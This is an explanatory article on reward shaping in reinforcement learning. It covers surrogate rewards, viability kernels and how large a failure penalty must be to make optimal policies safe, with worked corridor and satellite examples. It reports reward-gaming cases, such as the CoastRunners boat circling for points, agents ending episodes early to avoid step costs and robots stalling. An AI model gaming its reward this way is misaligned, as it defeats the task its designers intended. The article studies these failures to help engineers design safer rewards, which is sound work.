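# Reward shaping and safety: when surrogate rewards make failure penalties critical

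## What reward shaping is and what counts as failure

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designer adds to the task's own reward, or replaces it, so that the program gets feedback more often. This makes many tasks learnable, but it can also change which behaviour scores best. Suppose a small robot has to drive along a shelf and stop on a mark close to the edge. It would stop on the mark too rarely to learn from a reward for doing so, so the designer rewards the robot for every moment it spends near the mark, at any speed. A robot that speeds toward the mark starts earning rewards sooner than one that brakes in time, but then it falls off the shelf. If early rewards count for much more than late ones, speeding can score highest, and a learning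 algorithm that works perfectly will learn to do it.

The usual remedy is a penalty for falling, but it is hard to decide how large the penalty should be, and engineers have mostly relied on judgement. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that some finite penalty always suffices, provided there is a limit to how long the system can carry on once failure is unavoidable. The size needed depends on the rewards, on how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, and on how the system moves.

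### Rewards, returns and optimal policies

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which for the robot is its position and speed. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as accelerate or brake. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "accelerate until ten centimetres from the mark, then brake". After each action, the agent (the program that chooses the actions) receives a *reward*, a single number. Here the reward is 1 near the mark and 0 elsewhere.

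The *return* adds up the rewards from a given moment onwards, each multiplied by a power of the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ below 1, the sum stays finite even if the task never ends, and an early reward is worth more than a late one. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

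Where time runs continuously, the weight on a reward at time t is e^(−t/τ), and the two forms agree when γ = e^(−1/τ). The constant τ is a span of time, roughly how far ahead rewards still matter. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a τ of about 9.5 steps and a factor of 0.6 to about 2. (Massiani and colleagues call τ the "discount rate", which can mislead, since a larger τ means less discounting.)

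Changing the discount factor γ can change which policy is better, even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers for the shelf example, that the charging robot is near the mark at steps 3 and 4 and hits the floor at step 6, after which it earns nothing. The careful robot arrives at step 8 and stays for good. With γ = 0.9, charging returns 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 1.39 and the careful approach returns 0.9⁸/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 4.30. With γ = 0.6, the returns are about 0.35 and 0.04, so the policy that ends in a fall is now the better one.

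A *value function* assigns to each state the return that the agent can expect from there, either under a particular policy or under the best one available. Murphy illustrates the second kind with a column of three cells with an exit at each end. The agent gets a reward of 1 for stepping into the bottom exit and nothing for any other step. With γ = 0.9, the cells are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81 from bottom to top, so the agent reaches the bottom exit by moving towards higher values. With γ = 0, only the bottom cell has any value. With γ = 1, the agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer down over up, because it can still reach the bottom exit later for the same reward.

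An *optimal policy* achieves the highest possible return from every state. There may be several, all with the same value function, and a learning algorithm may end up with any of them. Massiani and colleagues therefore require every optimal policy to avoid failure, not just one.

### Sparse rewards and denser substitutes

Murphy's column of cells has a *sparse reward*, meaning the agent receives nothing until it completes the task. The sparseness does no harm once the agent knows the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1, but it starts without them and has to reach the goal by accident before it has anything to learn from. With three cells, that happens quickly. If success takes twenty correct choices in a row between two actions, an agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and all its failed attempts receive the same reward. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko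 and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem, in which the agent needs many steps in its environment before it observes any reward information.

Delayed rewards also make learning harder. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that much of what makes a trip good or bad becomes clear only at its end. After an hour's drive, it is hard to work out which of thousands of steering movements deserve the credit. They see this as one reason designers are tempted to use shaping.

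Learning can still succeed when rewards are sparse. Developers often train language models on a single score for a whole response, and this works well. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to the training method carrying the final score back to earlier steps, which in effect gives the learner a dense signal. It also describes scores based on human feedback as usually informative and accurate.

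A *surrogate reward* is a denser reward that the designer uses in place of a sparse one. It is available over a larger part of the state space, or at more moments, so a slightly better attempt can score slightly higher, which gives the learner a direction in which to improve. Massiani and colleagues use a simplified satellite, described by its distance from the planet and its radial speed, that must come to rest at distance 10. The sparse reward is 1 at exactly that distance with zero speed, and 0 everywhere else. Their surrogate is 1 whenever the distance is between 9 and 11. This reward is far easier to find, but a satellite speeding outwards through the band receives as much per second as one that holds its position there.

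Designers use such substitutes when rewards are sparse, but also because they often cannot define success mathematically, as with "drive well".

### Adding to a reward and replacing it

"Shaping" refers to two practices that differ in what they keep of the original task. In the first, the designer adds a shaping term F to the true reward r, so that the agent learns from r′ = r + F. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which added terms are certain to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Other terms may change it. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent given an added reward for making contact with the ball might learn to touch and release it repeatedly for the whole game.

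In the second practice, the surrogate replaces the true reward. The satellite's band is an example, because nothing in it refers to coming to rest. Massiani and colleagues also call this practice reward shaping, and they find that penalties become critical here when the surrogate is poorly specified.

A designer who keeps r and F separate can report the return under each, as Knox and colleagues recommend, and notice when the shaped score rises while the true one falls. If the designer has replaced r instead, there may be no true score to check. Knox and colleagues concede that the distinction is less clear in tasks such as driving, where no one has supplied a true reward. Whether a given term measures an outcome or only hints at how to reach it is then partly a judgement.

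Replacing the sparse reward can also remove a safety property that nobody deliberately built into it. A satellite at rest at distance 10 can avoid failure indefinitely, so it receives the sparse reward only in a state from which failure is avoidable. With the band reward, the satellite also receives reward on some paths that end in a crash.

### Failure, and the states already lost

The designer chooses the *failure set*, which contains the states that the agent must never enter. For the robot, the failure set is the floor. The satellite fails at any distance of 1 or less, where it crashes, and at any distance of 15 or more, where it leaves radio range. Massiani and colleagues treat failure as final, with no reward after it. In a later paper, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues also allow the agent to continue after failure and perhaps recover.

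Staying out of the failure set at each step is not enough, because an agent can reach a state from which failure is unavoidable. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. It has not hit anything yet, but it will hit the wall whatever it does. The problem is easier to miss when the wall is farther away. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop from 100 km/h and about 12 metres from 50 km/h. If it is 40 metres from a wall that it cannot steer around, it can easily stop in time from 50 km/h but not from 100 km/h, even though the impact is still two seconds away under full braking.

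A *viable state* is one from which the agent can avoid failure forever, and the *viability kernel* is the set of all such states. In symbols, with X_F for the failure set and x(t) for the state at time t:

X_V = { x : some policy starting from x keeps x(t) outside X_F for all t ≥ 0 }

A state is viable if at least one policy starting from it avoids failure forever. If no policy can do this, it is an *unviable state*. The charging robot is in an unviable state at step 3, even though it is still on the shelf, near the mark and earning reward.

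When outcomes are random, the definition must include a probability. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues require a policy that avoids failure with probability 1. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weaker condition, under which a state is viable if some policy avoids failure with probability at least 1 − δ over a finite number of steps.

Roboticists call the same idea an inevitable collision state. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, defined it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the robot follows, given how the robot and the obstacles move. LaValle works out the simplest case, a point of unit mass that can push itself forwards or backwards with a force of at most 1. From speed v it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so the lost region in front of an obstacle grows with the square of the speed. In more complicated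 surroundings, the lost region may look nothing like the obstacle. LaValle gives the example of a small aeroplane that has flown into a cave with a maze of corridors. If no manoeuvre can save it, every state inside the cave is lost, and so is every state outside from which the aeroplane can no longer avoid going in.

Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, build this distinction into a safety filter, a program that corrects the planner's commands, for a simulated racing car. They label a state safe only if at least one emergency manoeuvre within the car's steering and motor limits would keep it clear of obstacles. Labels that record only whether the car is touching an obstacle miss this difference, which grows with speed. On 200 held-out track layouts, the planner alone produced 12 unsafe runs and the filtered planner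 produced none. The comparison tests the filter as a whole, so it does not show how much the labels contributed.

Papers define "safe state" differently. Vamsi and colleagues don't call a state safe if the car cannot stop in time, whereas *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* calls every state outside the failure set safe and notes that some safe states inevitably lead to failure. The terms "viable" and "unviable" avoid this confusion.

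### The failure penalty, and two meanings of "safe"

A *safe policy* never reaches the failure set from any viable state. Unviable states don't count, because every policy fails from them. To make safe policies score highest, the designer subtracts a *failure penalty* p, a positive number, from the reward r when the agent enters the failure set, so the reward for that moment becomes r − p. Some authors write the same penalty as a reward of −p.

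Since the penalty comes at the moment of failure, discounting shrinks it like any other late reward. In the shelf example with γ = 0.6, the robot falls at step 6, so a penalty of 10 reduces the return of the charge by 10 × 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.47, from 0.35 to −0.12. This is below the careful approach's return of 0.04. A penalty of 5 leaves the charge with a return of 0.11, which is still higher than that of the careful approach. The designer could avoid the delay by penalising unviable states as soon as the agent enters them, but this requires knowing where they are. Although the failure set is usually easy to write down, Massiani, Heim and colleagues note that the viability kernel is rarely known accurately.

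A penalty added to a reward is itself a form of shaping, which leads to a second confusion over the word "safe". Some papers use the term "safe reward shaping", and Knox and colleagues explain that "safe" there means a guarantee that the shaping "will not harm learning", rather than that it avoids harm to people or property. A common guarantee of this kind is *policy invariance*, which means that the optimal policies are the same with the shaping as without it. This guarantee doesn't fix a flawed reward. If the true reward for a delivery robot counts only parcels per hour, and the best policy under it knocks pedestrians over, then policy-invariant shaping leaves that policy the best one and may help the robot learn it sooner. The failure penalty on the shelf is not policy-invariant, because it keeps the robot from falling by changing the optimal policy from charging to braking.

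## How a surrogate reward can make failure pay

### When a reward for success is enough

Some tasks need no failure penalty. For example, a task might give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with success possible only in viable states and reachable from all of them. An agent that leaves the viability kernel gets no further reward, because it can never return: any state with a way back would itself be viable. An agent that stays in the kernel and heads for the goal has a positive return, although heavy discounting may make it very small. Every optimal policy under this sparse reward is therefore safe.

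This reasoning assumes that success either ends the task or keeps earning reward while the agent maintains it, as when a satellite holds its position. It also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. If a shortcut to the goal carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of a fall, getting the reward sooner could outweigh the risk, and the best policy under the sparse reward would sometimes fail.

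When success is out of reach, a reward for success alone does not discourage failure. Suppose the agent is in a locked room with a pit in the floor, and the goal is outside. It earns 0 whether it waits forever or jumps, so both choices are optimal and a learning algorithm may end up with either. Any positive penalty for failure makes waiting the better choice. Massiani and colleagues conclude that the designer can treat success and failure separately. They also test a satellite with no task, whose reward is 0 everywhere. With a penalty of 1, the value function was negative in every unviable state and zero in every viable one, so it identified the viability kernel exactly.

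The difference can be very small, though. In that simulation it was only 0.0054, because the slowest failures were so far in the future that discounting removed almost all of the penalty. A program that approximates the value function could easily miss a difference this small.

### A corridor with two routes

The trouble starts when an agent receives positive reward in unviable states. In an invented example, an agent stands at a fork in a corridor and picks a route at step 0. After that it cannot stop, turn back or change routes. The safe route reaches a goal at step 10, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The other route runs down a slope too steep to climb, passes through five unviable states at steps 1 to 5, and ends in failure at the bottom at step 6. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward at step k is multiplied by 0.9ᵏ.

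Write S for the return of the safe route, U for the return of the failing route before any penalty, and n for the step at which the agent fails. The safe route is better if

S > U − p × 0.9ⁿ, which means p > (U − S) / 0.9ⁿ.

The agent has a choice only at the fork, so the right-hand side is the exact threshold. If the threshold is negative, no penalty is needed.

With the sparse reward, S = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 and U = 0, and the agent takes the safe route. Now suppose that the slope happens to run towards the goal, and that the designer pays the agent 0.2 for each step that brings it closer in a straight line. The failing route then returns

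U = 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.2 × 3.686 ≈ 0.737,

which is more than twice the return of the safe route. The agent chooses the slope unless p > (0.737 − 0.349) / 0.9⁶ = 0.388 / 0.5314 ≈ 0.73. The same calculation gives the thresholds for other rewards:

| Reward | Safe route (S) | Failing route (U) | Weight on the penalty (0.9ⁿ) | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal only | 0.349 | 0 | 0.5314 | none needed |
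| 1 at the goal, 0.2 in each of 5 unviable states | 0.349 | 0.737 | 0.5314 | 0.73 |
| 1 at the goal, 1 in each of 5 unviable states | 0.349 | 3.686 | 0.5314 | 6.28 |
| 1 at the goal, 0.2 in each of 20 unviable states | 0.349 | 1.581 | 0.1094 | 11.26 |
| 1 at the goal, −1 for every step before the end | −5.165 | −3.686 | 0.5314 | 2.78 |

Raising the reward on the slope fivefold, from 0.2 to 1, raises the threshold almost ninefold. This is because the 0.349 from the goal offsets nearly half of the reward the agent collects at the lower rate, but less than a tenth at the higher one.

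Lengthening the slope from five unviable states to twenty delays failure until step 21 and raises the threshold from 0.73 to 11.26. The extra states only about double the reward that the agent collects on the way down. Most of the increase in the threshold comes from the delay, which cuts the weight on the penalty from 0.53 to 0.11. If the weight had stayed at 0.53, a penalty of 2.32 would have been enough.

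In the last row, the safe route gives the agent a reward of -1 at each of steps 1 to 9 and +1 at step 10. The failing route gives it -1 at each of steps 1 to 5 and 0 after that. Both returns are negative, but the failing route's return is higher, so the agent prefers that route unless the penalty exceeds 2.78.

A penalty of 5, five times the value of the goal, would keep an agent that had learned perfectly off the slope in three of the five rows. The agent would still take the slope in the other two, even though a designer might reasonably guess that this penalty would make it careful.

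### Which rewards raise the required penalty

Massiani and colleagues sort the parts of a surrogate reward by sign and by whether the agent receives them in viable or unviable states.

They call positive rewards in viable states and negative rewards in unviable states *benign*. Benign rewards never raise the required penalty, and they may lower it. An agent can collect a viable state's reward only before it leaves the kernel, and an agent that stays can collect it too, so the reward never favours leaving. If the designer of the corridor also gives a reward of 0.2 in each of the nine viable states on the safe route, the return from that route is about 1.45. The slope with five states then needs no penalty, and the threshold for the slope with twenty falls from 11.26 to 1.19. "Benign" refers only to safety, and an agent with such rewards may still earn more reward by lingering in a viable state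 than by finishing the task.

*Positive rewards in unviable states* can raise the required penalty, as in the three middle rows of the table. Designers usually put them there by accident, because they base rewards on quantities that are easy to measure, such as distance or speed, and most of these take the same values on both sides of the kernel's boundary. For example, a car that is already too close to the next one to brake in time gets the same reward for driving fast as a car at a safe distance.

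*BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of trained agents, gives an example from the training of a simulated driver. Collisions dominated the reward at first, and the agent learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane, which raised its survival score from 0.04 to 0.85 over four million steps. It then learned to speed up and began to hit other cars more often. Collisions were still penalised, but the agent gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost from the extra crashes.

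*Negative rewards in viable states* also raise the required penalty, because they lower the return from safe behaviour. A negative reward on every step has this effect, but it also lowers the return from failing, which reduces the required penalty. In the corridor, the threshold would be 9.72 if the agent received the negative reward only on the safe route. Applying it on the slope as well lowers the threshold to 2.78. The second effect only partly offsets the first, because the agent spends fewer steps on the slope.

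To use these categories, a designer needs some idea of where the viability kernel lies. Massiani and colleagues note that engineers sometimes know a region that certainly contains the kernel, or a region that certainly lies inside it. For a car, the braking distance gives a rough estimate of both regions.

### Three rewards for one satellite

Massiani and colleagues measured these effects with the simplified satellite that has to come to rest at distance 10 from its planet. Its distance x₁ and its radial speed x₂ follow the equations

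dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = −g/x₁² + ω²x₁ + u

with g = 10 and ω = 0.1. The term g/x₁² is gravity, and ω²x₁ is the outward pull that comes from circling the planet at a constant angular speed ω. The thruster supplies u, which lies between −1 and 1. At distance 10, gravity and the outward pull both equal 0.1 and cancel, so a satellite at rest there needs no thrust.

The simulation covers distances from 0 to 16 and speeds from −5 to 7 on a grid of 401 × 301 points, about 120,000 states. The satellite chooses its thrust once per second and fails if its distance is at most 1 or at least 15. The discount factor is 0.6. Massiani and colleagues computed the value functions by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values stop changing. No learning takes place, so a bad policy in these results comes from the reward and not from poor training.

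They looked for a penalty large enough to make every way of staying in the kernel worth more than every way of leaving it. This condition guarantees safety but is stricter than necessary, because it compares the worst-placed viable satellite with the best-placed unviable one, even if no satellite ever has to choose between those two situations. The penalties below are therefore sufficient, but the exact thresholds may be lower.

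With the sparse reward, any positive penalty is enough. The satellite can start from any viable state and come to rest at distance 10, so its best policy would be safe even without a penalty.

The position-only reward, given anywhere between distances 9 and 11 regardless of speed, needs a penalty of 111. A satellite passing distance 11 on its way out can stop before distance 15 only if its speed is below about 2.7. At a speed of 3 it is already in an unviable state, but it still collects the reward. The reward looks like a sensible relaxation of the sparse reward because the target is in the middle of the band and the satellite has to enter the band to succeed. The value function also still peaks around the target, so a designer who checked the peak would not notice the problem.

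The low discount factor is a major reason the penalty has to be so large. A failure nine seconds ahead is weighted by 0.6⁹ ≈ 0.01, so a penalty of about 99 is needed to cancel an immediate reward of 1. In the simulation, most unviable states already had low values with a penalty of 1, but some still had higher values than viable ones.

The paper's other surrogate reward subtracts 1 for every second the satellite spends at a speed of 2 or more, plus u² for its thrust, and needs a failure penalty of 136. This reward also looks sensible, since a fast satellite is hard to control and fuel is limited, and the value function again peaks in the right place. But a fast satellite has to use its thruster to avoid failure, and the reward subtracts more when it does. Suppose the satellite is at distance 5 and moving outwards at speed 4. It can still stop in time, but braking at full thrust loses 2 +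 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 in the first two seconds alone. If it switches the thruster off, it drifts out of radio range within three seconds, after losing 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96, and loses nothing more. Without a failure penalty, drifting out of range is therefore the better policy.

Rewards for position can cause similar trouble on legged robots. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a robot whose main reward depends on being at a target position at the end of an *episode*, one run of the task. Without a further precaution, the policy learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The simulated episode ended before this did any harm, but a real robot has no reset and would have crashed.

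### Failing early to stop the costs

Designers often penalize an agent for every step to make it hurry. As the corridor and satellite examples show, the agent can also reduce its total step penalty by failing, because failure ends the task and the agent then receives 0 instead of a long series of penalties.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this result for an idealised agent that knows how its environment works and maximises its expected reward. "Death" means that the agent receives no further observations or rewards, which it values the same as a reward of 0 forever. If all rewards are zero or more, the agent avoids actions that lead to certain death. If all rewards are negative, the same agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

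Adding the same constant to every reward can turn the best policy into the worst if the agent can end the task. In a task that never ends, the constant makes no difference because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, isolates this effect in an environment with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. The best policy is to last as long as possible in the version where every reward is +1, and to end the episode at once in the version where every reward is −1.

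The problem is well known in imitation learning, in which a program learns a reward from demonstrations instead of receiving one from the designer. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it "termination bias". One popular formula for the learned reward is the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1, so it is never positive. In the paper's experiments, agents with this reward failed to learn tasks that could end in several ways, only some of them successful.

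*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) maps how the total cost of balancing a simulated pendulum varies with the controller's settings. The cost at each step depends on the square of the pendulum's angle from the vertical and the square of the force the controller applies. When the simulation also stopped the episode as soon as the pendulum strayed too far, a new local optimum appeared, meaning a setting better than all similar ones though not necessarily the best overall. With that setting, the controller drove the pendulum to the stopping point and so avoided the costs of the remaining steps.

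The best policy for the pendulum is still to keep it upright, which incurs almost no step cost. A penalty above the exact threshold guarantees only that the best policy is safe, and a training method that improves its policy through small changes can get stuck at a bad policy before it finds the best one. In the pendulum, step costs therefore lead to early failure in a second way, which can occur even when failing is not optimal.

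Hämäläinen and colleagues give two remedies, a penalty for ending the episode early and a bonus for every step the agent survives. In the corridor, a survival bonus of 1 would cancel the step cost and restore the sparse reward, so no penalty would be needed. The agent also receives this bonus in unviable states, but it receives it for longer if it stays safe.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) reports a less clear case. A simulated robot arm had to reach a point without hitting two pillars that it could not see, and it was penalized for its distance from the point and for each step. In preliminary runs in which a collision ended the episode, the policy collided every time unless the reward included an extra term for keeping clear of the pillars. An agent trying to end the episode early to avoid further penalties would behave this way.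 Hao describes the outcome as a failure to learn, though, and a collision rate of 100% fits either explanation.

In Hao's main experiments, episodes continued after a collision, and the step cost had a milder effect. It discouraged detours because they take time, and a penalty only for collisions gave the arm no reason to keep any distance from a pillar. Without the extra term, the trained arm passed within 9.6 millimetres of the pillars on average, compared with 47.9 millimetres with it, and began to hit them when they were slightly thicker than in training.

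### Delaying the end to keep earning

Rewards given at every step have the opposite effect. The agent keeps collecting them until the task ends, so it may put off ending the task, even when it would end in success.

*Sight Over Site* (2025) reports this problem in an inspection robot. The robot had to find a position from which it could see a target, and it received a reward at every step for facing the right way. During training it often rotated in place until its 100 steps ran out, even though it received a penalty for timing out and a bonus for success. The developers added a small penalty for each step, which made stalling less attractive. A larger step penalty would have brought back the risk of early failure.

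Discounting can make an agent stall even without a step reward. The legged robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* received small penalties throughout the episode, with larger ones while it walked, and its main reward at the end. Since later penalties count for less, the policy learned to stand still for most of the episode and then sprint to the target.

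The best-known example of endless collecting is an agent racing a boat in the game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players are supposed to finish a race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained the agent on the points, assuming they would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

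DeepMind (2020) later described the points as a shaping reward that had changed the optimal policy. But the points were the agent's only reward, so they replaced the task's reward rather than adding to it. The boat lost little by crashing because the game let it carry on afterwards. If the designers had put crashes in the failure set, with a large enough penalty, the agent would have had to drive more carefully. It could still have circled in the lagoon, because a failure penalty protects only against outcomes in the failure set, and never finishing the race would not have been one of them.

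Language models that write reward functions make the same mistake. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, gave a model a description of a task, had it write a reward function as a short program, and trained an agent on the result. In one task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. One reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

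With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 per forward step makes an unbroken run of forward steps worth up to 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, while the reward for success is at most 1 in these environments. Moving in a circle is worth somewhat less than an unbroken run because turning earns nothing, and reaching the goal ends the bonuses. Wang and colleagues note that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer episodes. A bonus that the agent can collect only once, such as one for picking up the key, does not accumulate, although it can still change which route the agent prefers.

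On the key-and-door task, agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without shaping and in an average of 58.3% with a reward that the model wrote in one attempt. The standard deviation across the ten runs was 47 percentage points, because some of the rewards worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. On a grid with a strip of lava, where a wrong step ends the episode, shaping lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%. These figures count only successes, so they don't show how many failures came from walking into the lava and how many from running out of time.

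Wang and colleagues also tested an automatic warning. After a short training run, their program flagged any reward function that gave an average shaped return above 0.5 while the agent succeeded in fewer than 20% of episodes. The language model then received the warning along with the results and rewrote the function. With this and similar checks, success on the key-and-door task rose to 97.6%.

The warning may explain only part of the improvement. When the language model received a full description of the task and a list of common mistakes from the start, revising the reward brought no statistically reliable gain in any of six comparisons. The check also produced false alarms. It fired in every round on simulated running tasks, which have no defined point of success, and the model responded by removing parts of the reward that had been helping.

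## How large the failure penalty must be

### Two versions of the problem

A designer who wants a safe agent is looking for the policy with the highest return among those that never fail. This is the constrained problem. Its value from a viable state x is

V(x) = the highest G(x, u) over all safe policies u,

where G(x, u) is the return from x under policy u. Solving it directly is hard, because the designer would have to know which policies are safe, and therefore where the viability kernel lies. Most designers instead let the agent choose among all policies and subtract a penalty for failing, which gives the penalised problem:

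V_p(x) = the highest value of G(x, u) − p × ρ(x, u) over all policies u.

Here ρ(x, u) is the discounted failure, which is γᵗ if policy u fails after t steps and 0 if it never fails. In the corridor, ρ is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 for the slope and 0 for the safe route.

A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so it has the same score in both problems. The best safe policy from x therefore scores V(x) in the penalised problem for any p. If, from every viable state x, every policy that fails scores less than V(x), then the two problems have the same optimal policies from those states, and V_p is a *safe value function*.

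Raising p lowers the score of every failing policy without changing V(x), so for any one failing policy, a large enough penalty brings its score below V(x). But the designer needs a single penalty that does this for all failing policies, from every viable state. There may be infinitely many such policies, and some may delay failure so long that discounting removes most of the penalty.

### From leaving the kernel to a formula

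Massiani and colleagues get around this by looking only at the moment when the agent leaves the viability kernel. Take any policy that fails from a viable state. There is a last step at which the agent is still in the kernel. Now take another policy that copies the failing one up to that step and then stays in the kernel for good. Both policies collect the same rewards until then, so only what follows can separate them. From that step on, the failing policy gets at most

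r_leave + γ × (the highest V_p of any unviable state),

and the copy can get at least

r_stay + γ × (the lowest V of any viable state).

Here r_leave is the highest reward for any action that does not lead into the kernel, and r_stay is the lowest reward for any action that does. If the upper expression is smaller than the lower one, the copy always has the higher value, so no optimal policy leaves the kernel. Massiani and colleagues call this the zeroth-order condition because it depends on the values but not on how steeply they change from state to state.

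The penalty affects this condition through the values of the unviable states. Let T_f be the largest number of steps the agent can take from an unviable state before it fails, and let R_U be the highest reward in any unviable state. The agent can collect R_U at most T_f + 1 times, counting the step at which it fails, and it pays the penalty after at most T_f steps. The value of any unviable state is therefore at most

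R_U × (1 + γ + … + γ^T_f) − p × γ^T_f = R_U × (1 − γ^(T_f+1)) / (1 − γ) − p × γ^T_f.

(If all the rewards in unviable states are negative, the designer should use 0 for R_U, because the agent may be able to fail sooner and stop the losses.) A larger p pushes this bound as low as the designer likes. Putting it into the zeroth-order condition and solving for p gives the sufficient bound

p* = [ R_U × (1 − γ^(T_f+1)) / (1 − γ) + (r_leave − r_stay) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T_f.

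Any positive penalty above p* produces a safe value function. The term in square brackets is the most an agent could gain by leaving the kernel, measured from the step after it leaves. Dividing by γ^T_f offsets the discounting, because the penalty comes T_f steps later.

The table defines each symbol and gives its value in the corridor where the agent receives 0.2 in each of five unviable states.

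| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| γ | Discount factor | 0.9 |
| T_f | Most steps from an unviable state to failure | 5 |
| R_U | Highest reward in an unviable state | 0.2 |
| r_leave | Highest reward for an action that does not lead into the kernel | 0.2 |
| r_stay | Lowest reward for an action that leads into the kernel | 0 |
| V_min | Lowest value of any viable state in the constrained problem | 0 |

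V_min is 0 because the agent has nothing left to earn once it has reached the goal, and that final state counts as viable. The formula gives

p* = (0.2 × 4.686 + 0.2 / 0.9 − 0) / 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.159 / 0.590 ≈ 1.96.

### Why the bound exceeds the exact threshold

The exact threshold for this corridor is 0.73, so the bound is more than two and a half times larger than necessary. About half of the excess comes from V_min. The formula assumes that an agent leaving the kernel gives up a state worth 0, but the agent at the fork gives up the safe route, which is worth 0.39 one step later. About a third comes from r_leave. The formula allows for a reward of 0.2 on leaving, although both choices at the fork earn nothing. The rest comes from a reward that the formula counts at the step of failure, where this agent gets none.

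The gap between p* and the exact threshold depends on the reward. With a reward of 1 in each of the five unviable states, p* is 9.8 and the exact threshold is 6.28. With 0.2 in each of twenty unviable states, they are 16.5 and 11.26. The gap is widest for the corridor with a step cost of 1, where p* is 11.6 and the exact threshold is 2.78, because the formula leaves out the step costs the agent incurs on its way down the slope.

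A designer can calculate p* for a corridor but rarely for a real machine, because V_min is itself the solution to part of the problem. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a cruder bound that needs only the highest reward r_max, the lowest reward r_min and a limit H on the number of steps between an unsafe action and the failure. In their version, the agent stays in the failure state forever and loses C at every step. This is safe if

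C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

The proof assumes that an agent heading for failure gets the highest reward at every step until it fails, and that a safe agent gets the lowest reward forever. Losing C at every step is equivalent to a single penalty of C / (1 − γ), which is the number to compare with p. In the corridor, with rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 6, C must exceed 0.88, which corresponds to a single penalty of 8.8. Most of the difference from 1.96 arises because the cruder bound counts the highest reward, 1, at every step of the slope, although the agent can earn it only at the goal.

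Thomas and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and H = 10 in their experiments. With these values and rewards between 0 and 1, the equivalent single penalty is about 10.6, roughly ten times the highest reward for one step. If the lowest reward is −1 instead of 0, the penalty rises to about 121, because failure must then be worse than staying safe and losing 1 at every step forever.

### Why a larger penalty changes nothing

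Above p*, the optimal policies never fail from a viable state, so they never incur the penalty from there. Raising the penalty further lowers the values of unviable states but doesn't change those of viable states. A designer who is unsure how large the penalty must be can therefore, in theory, choose one much larger than necessary. Most other reward weights don't work this way. Doubling the weight on fuel use, for example, will usually change the optimal driving policy.

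Penalties in optimisation often lack this property too. *CSPO* (2026) notes that a smooth penalty usually reproduces the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity, and that a finite coefficient is enough only for certain non-smooth penalties. Suppose the task is to make x as large as possible without exceeding 0. With a penalty of c × x² for positive x, the best choice is x = 1/(2c), which breaks the constraint for every finite c. The square is almost flat near 0, so a small violation adds almost no penalty. With a penalty of c × x for positive x, which has a kink at 0, any c above 1 makes x = 0 the best choice.

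The failure penalty is of the second kind because an agent can't enter the failure set by a small amount, and if the time to failure is at most T_f, discounting can't shrink the penalty below p × γ^T_f. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues therefore call the discounted failure an exact penalty function.

All of this applies to exactly optimal policies. The same paper warns that a very large penalty can cause numerical instability when a program approximates the value function, and *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether the guarantee holds under such approximation.

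### What the result assumes

The rewards must be bounded. For example, if a designer rewards speed without an upper limit and the agent can keep accelerating as it falls, R_U is infinite and the formula gives no finite penalty. The theorem also assumes that the agent stops after failing. Massiani and colleagues note that it extends to agents that continue after failure, but the penalty must then also cancel any reward the agent can earn afterwards.

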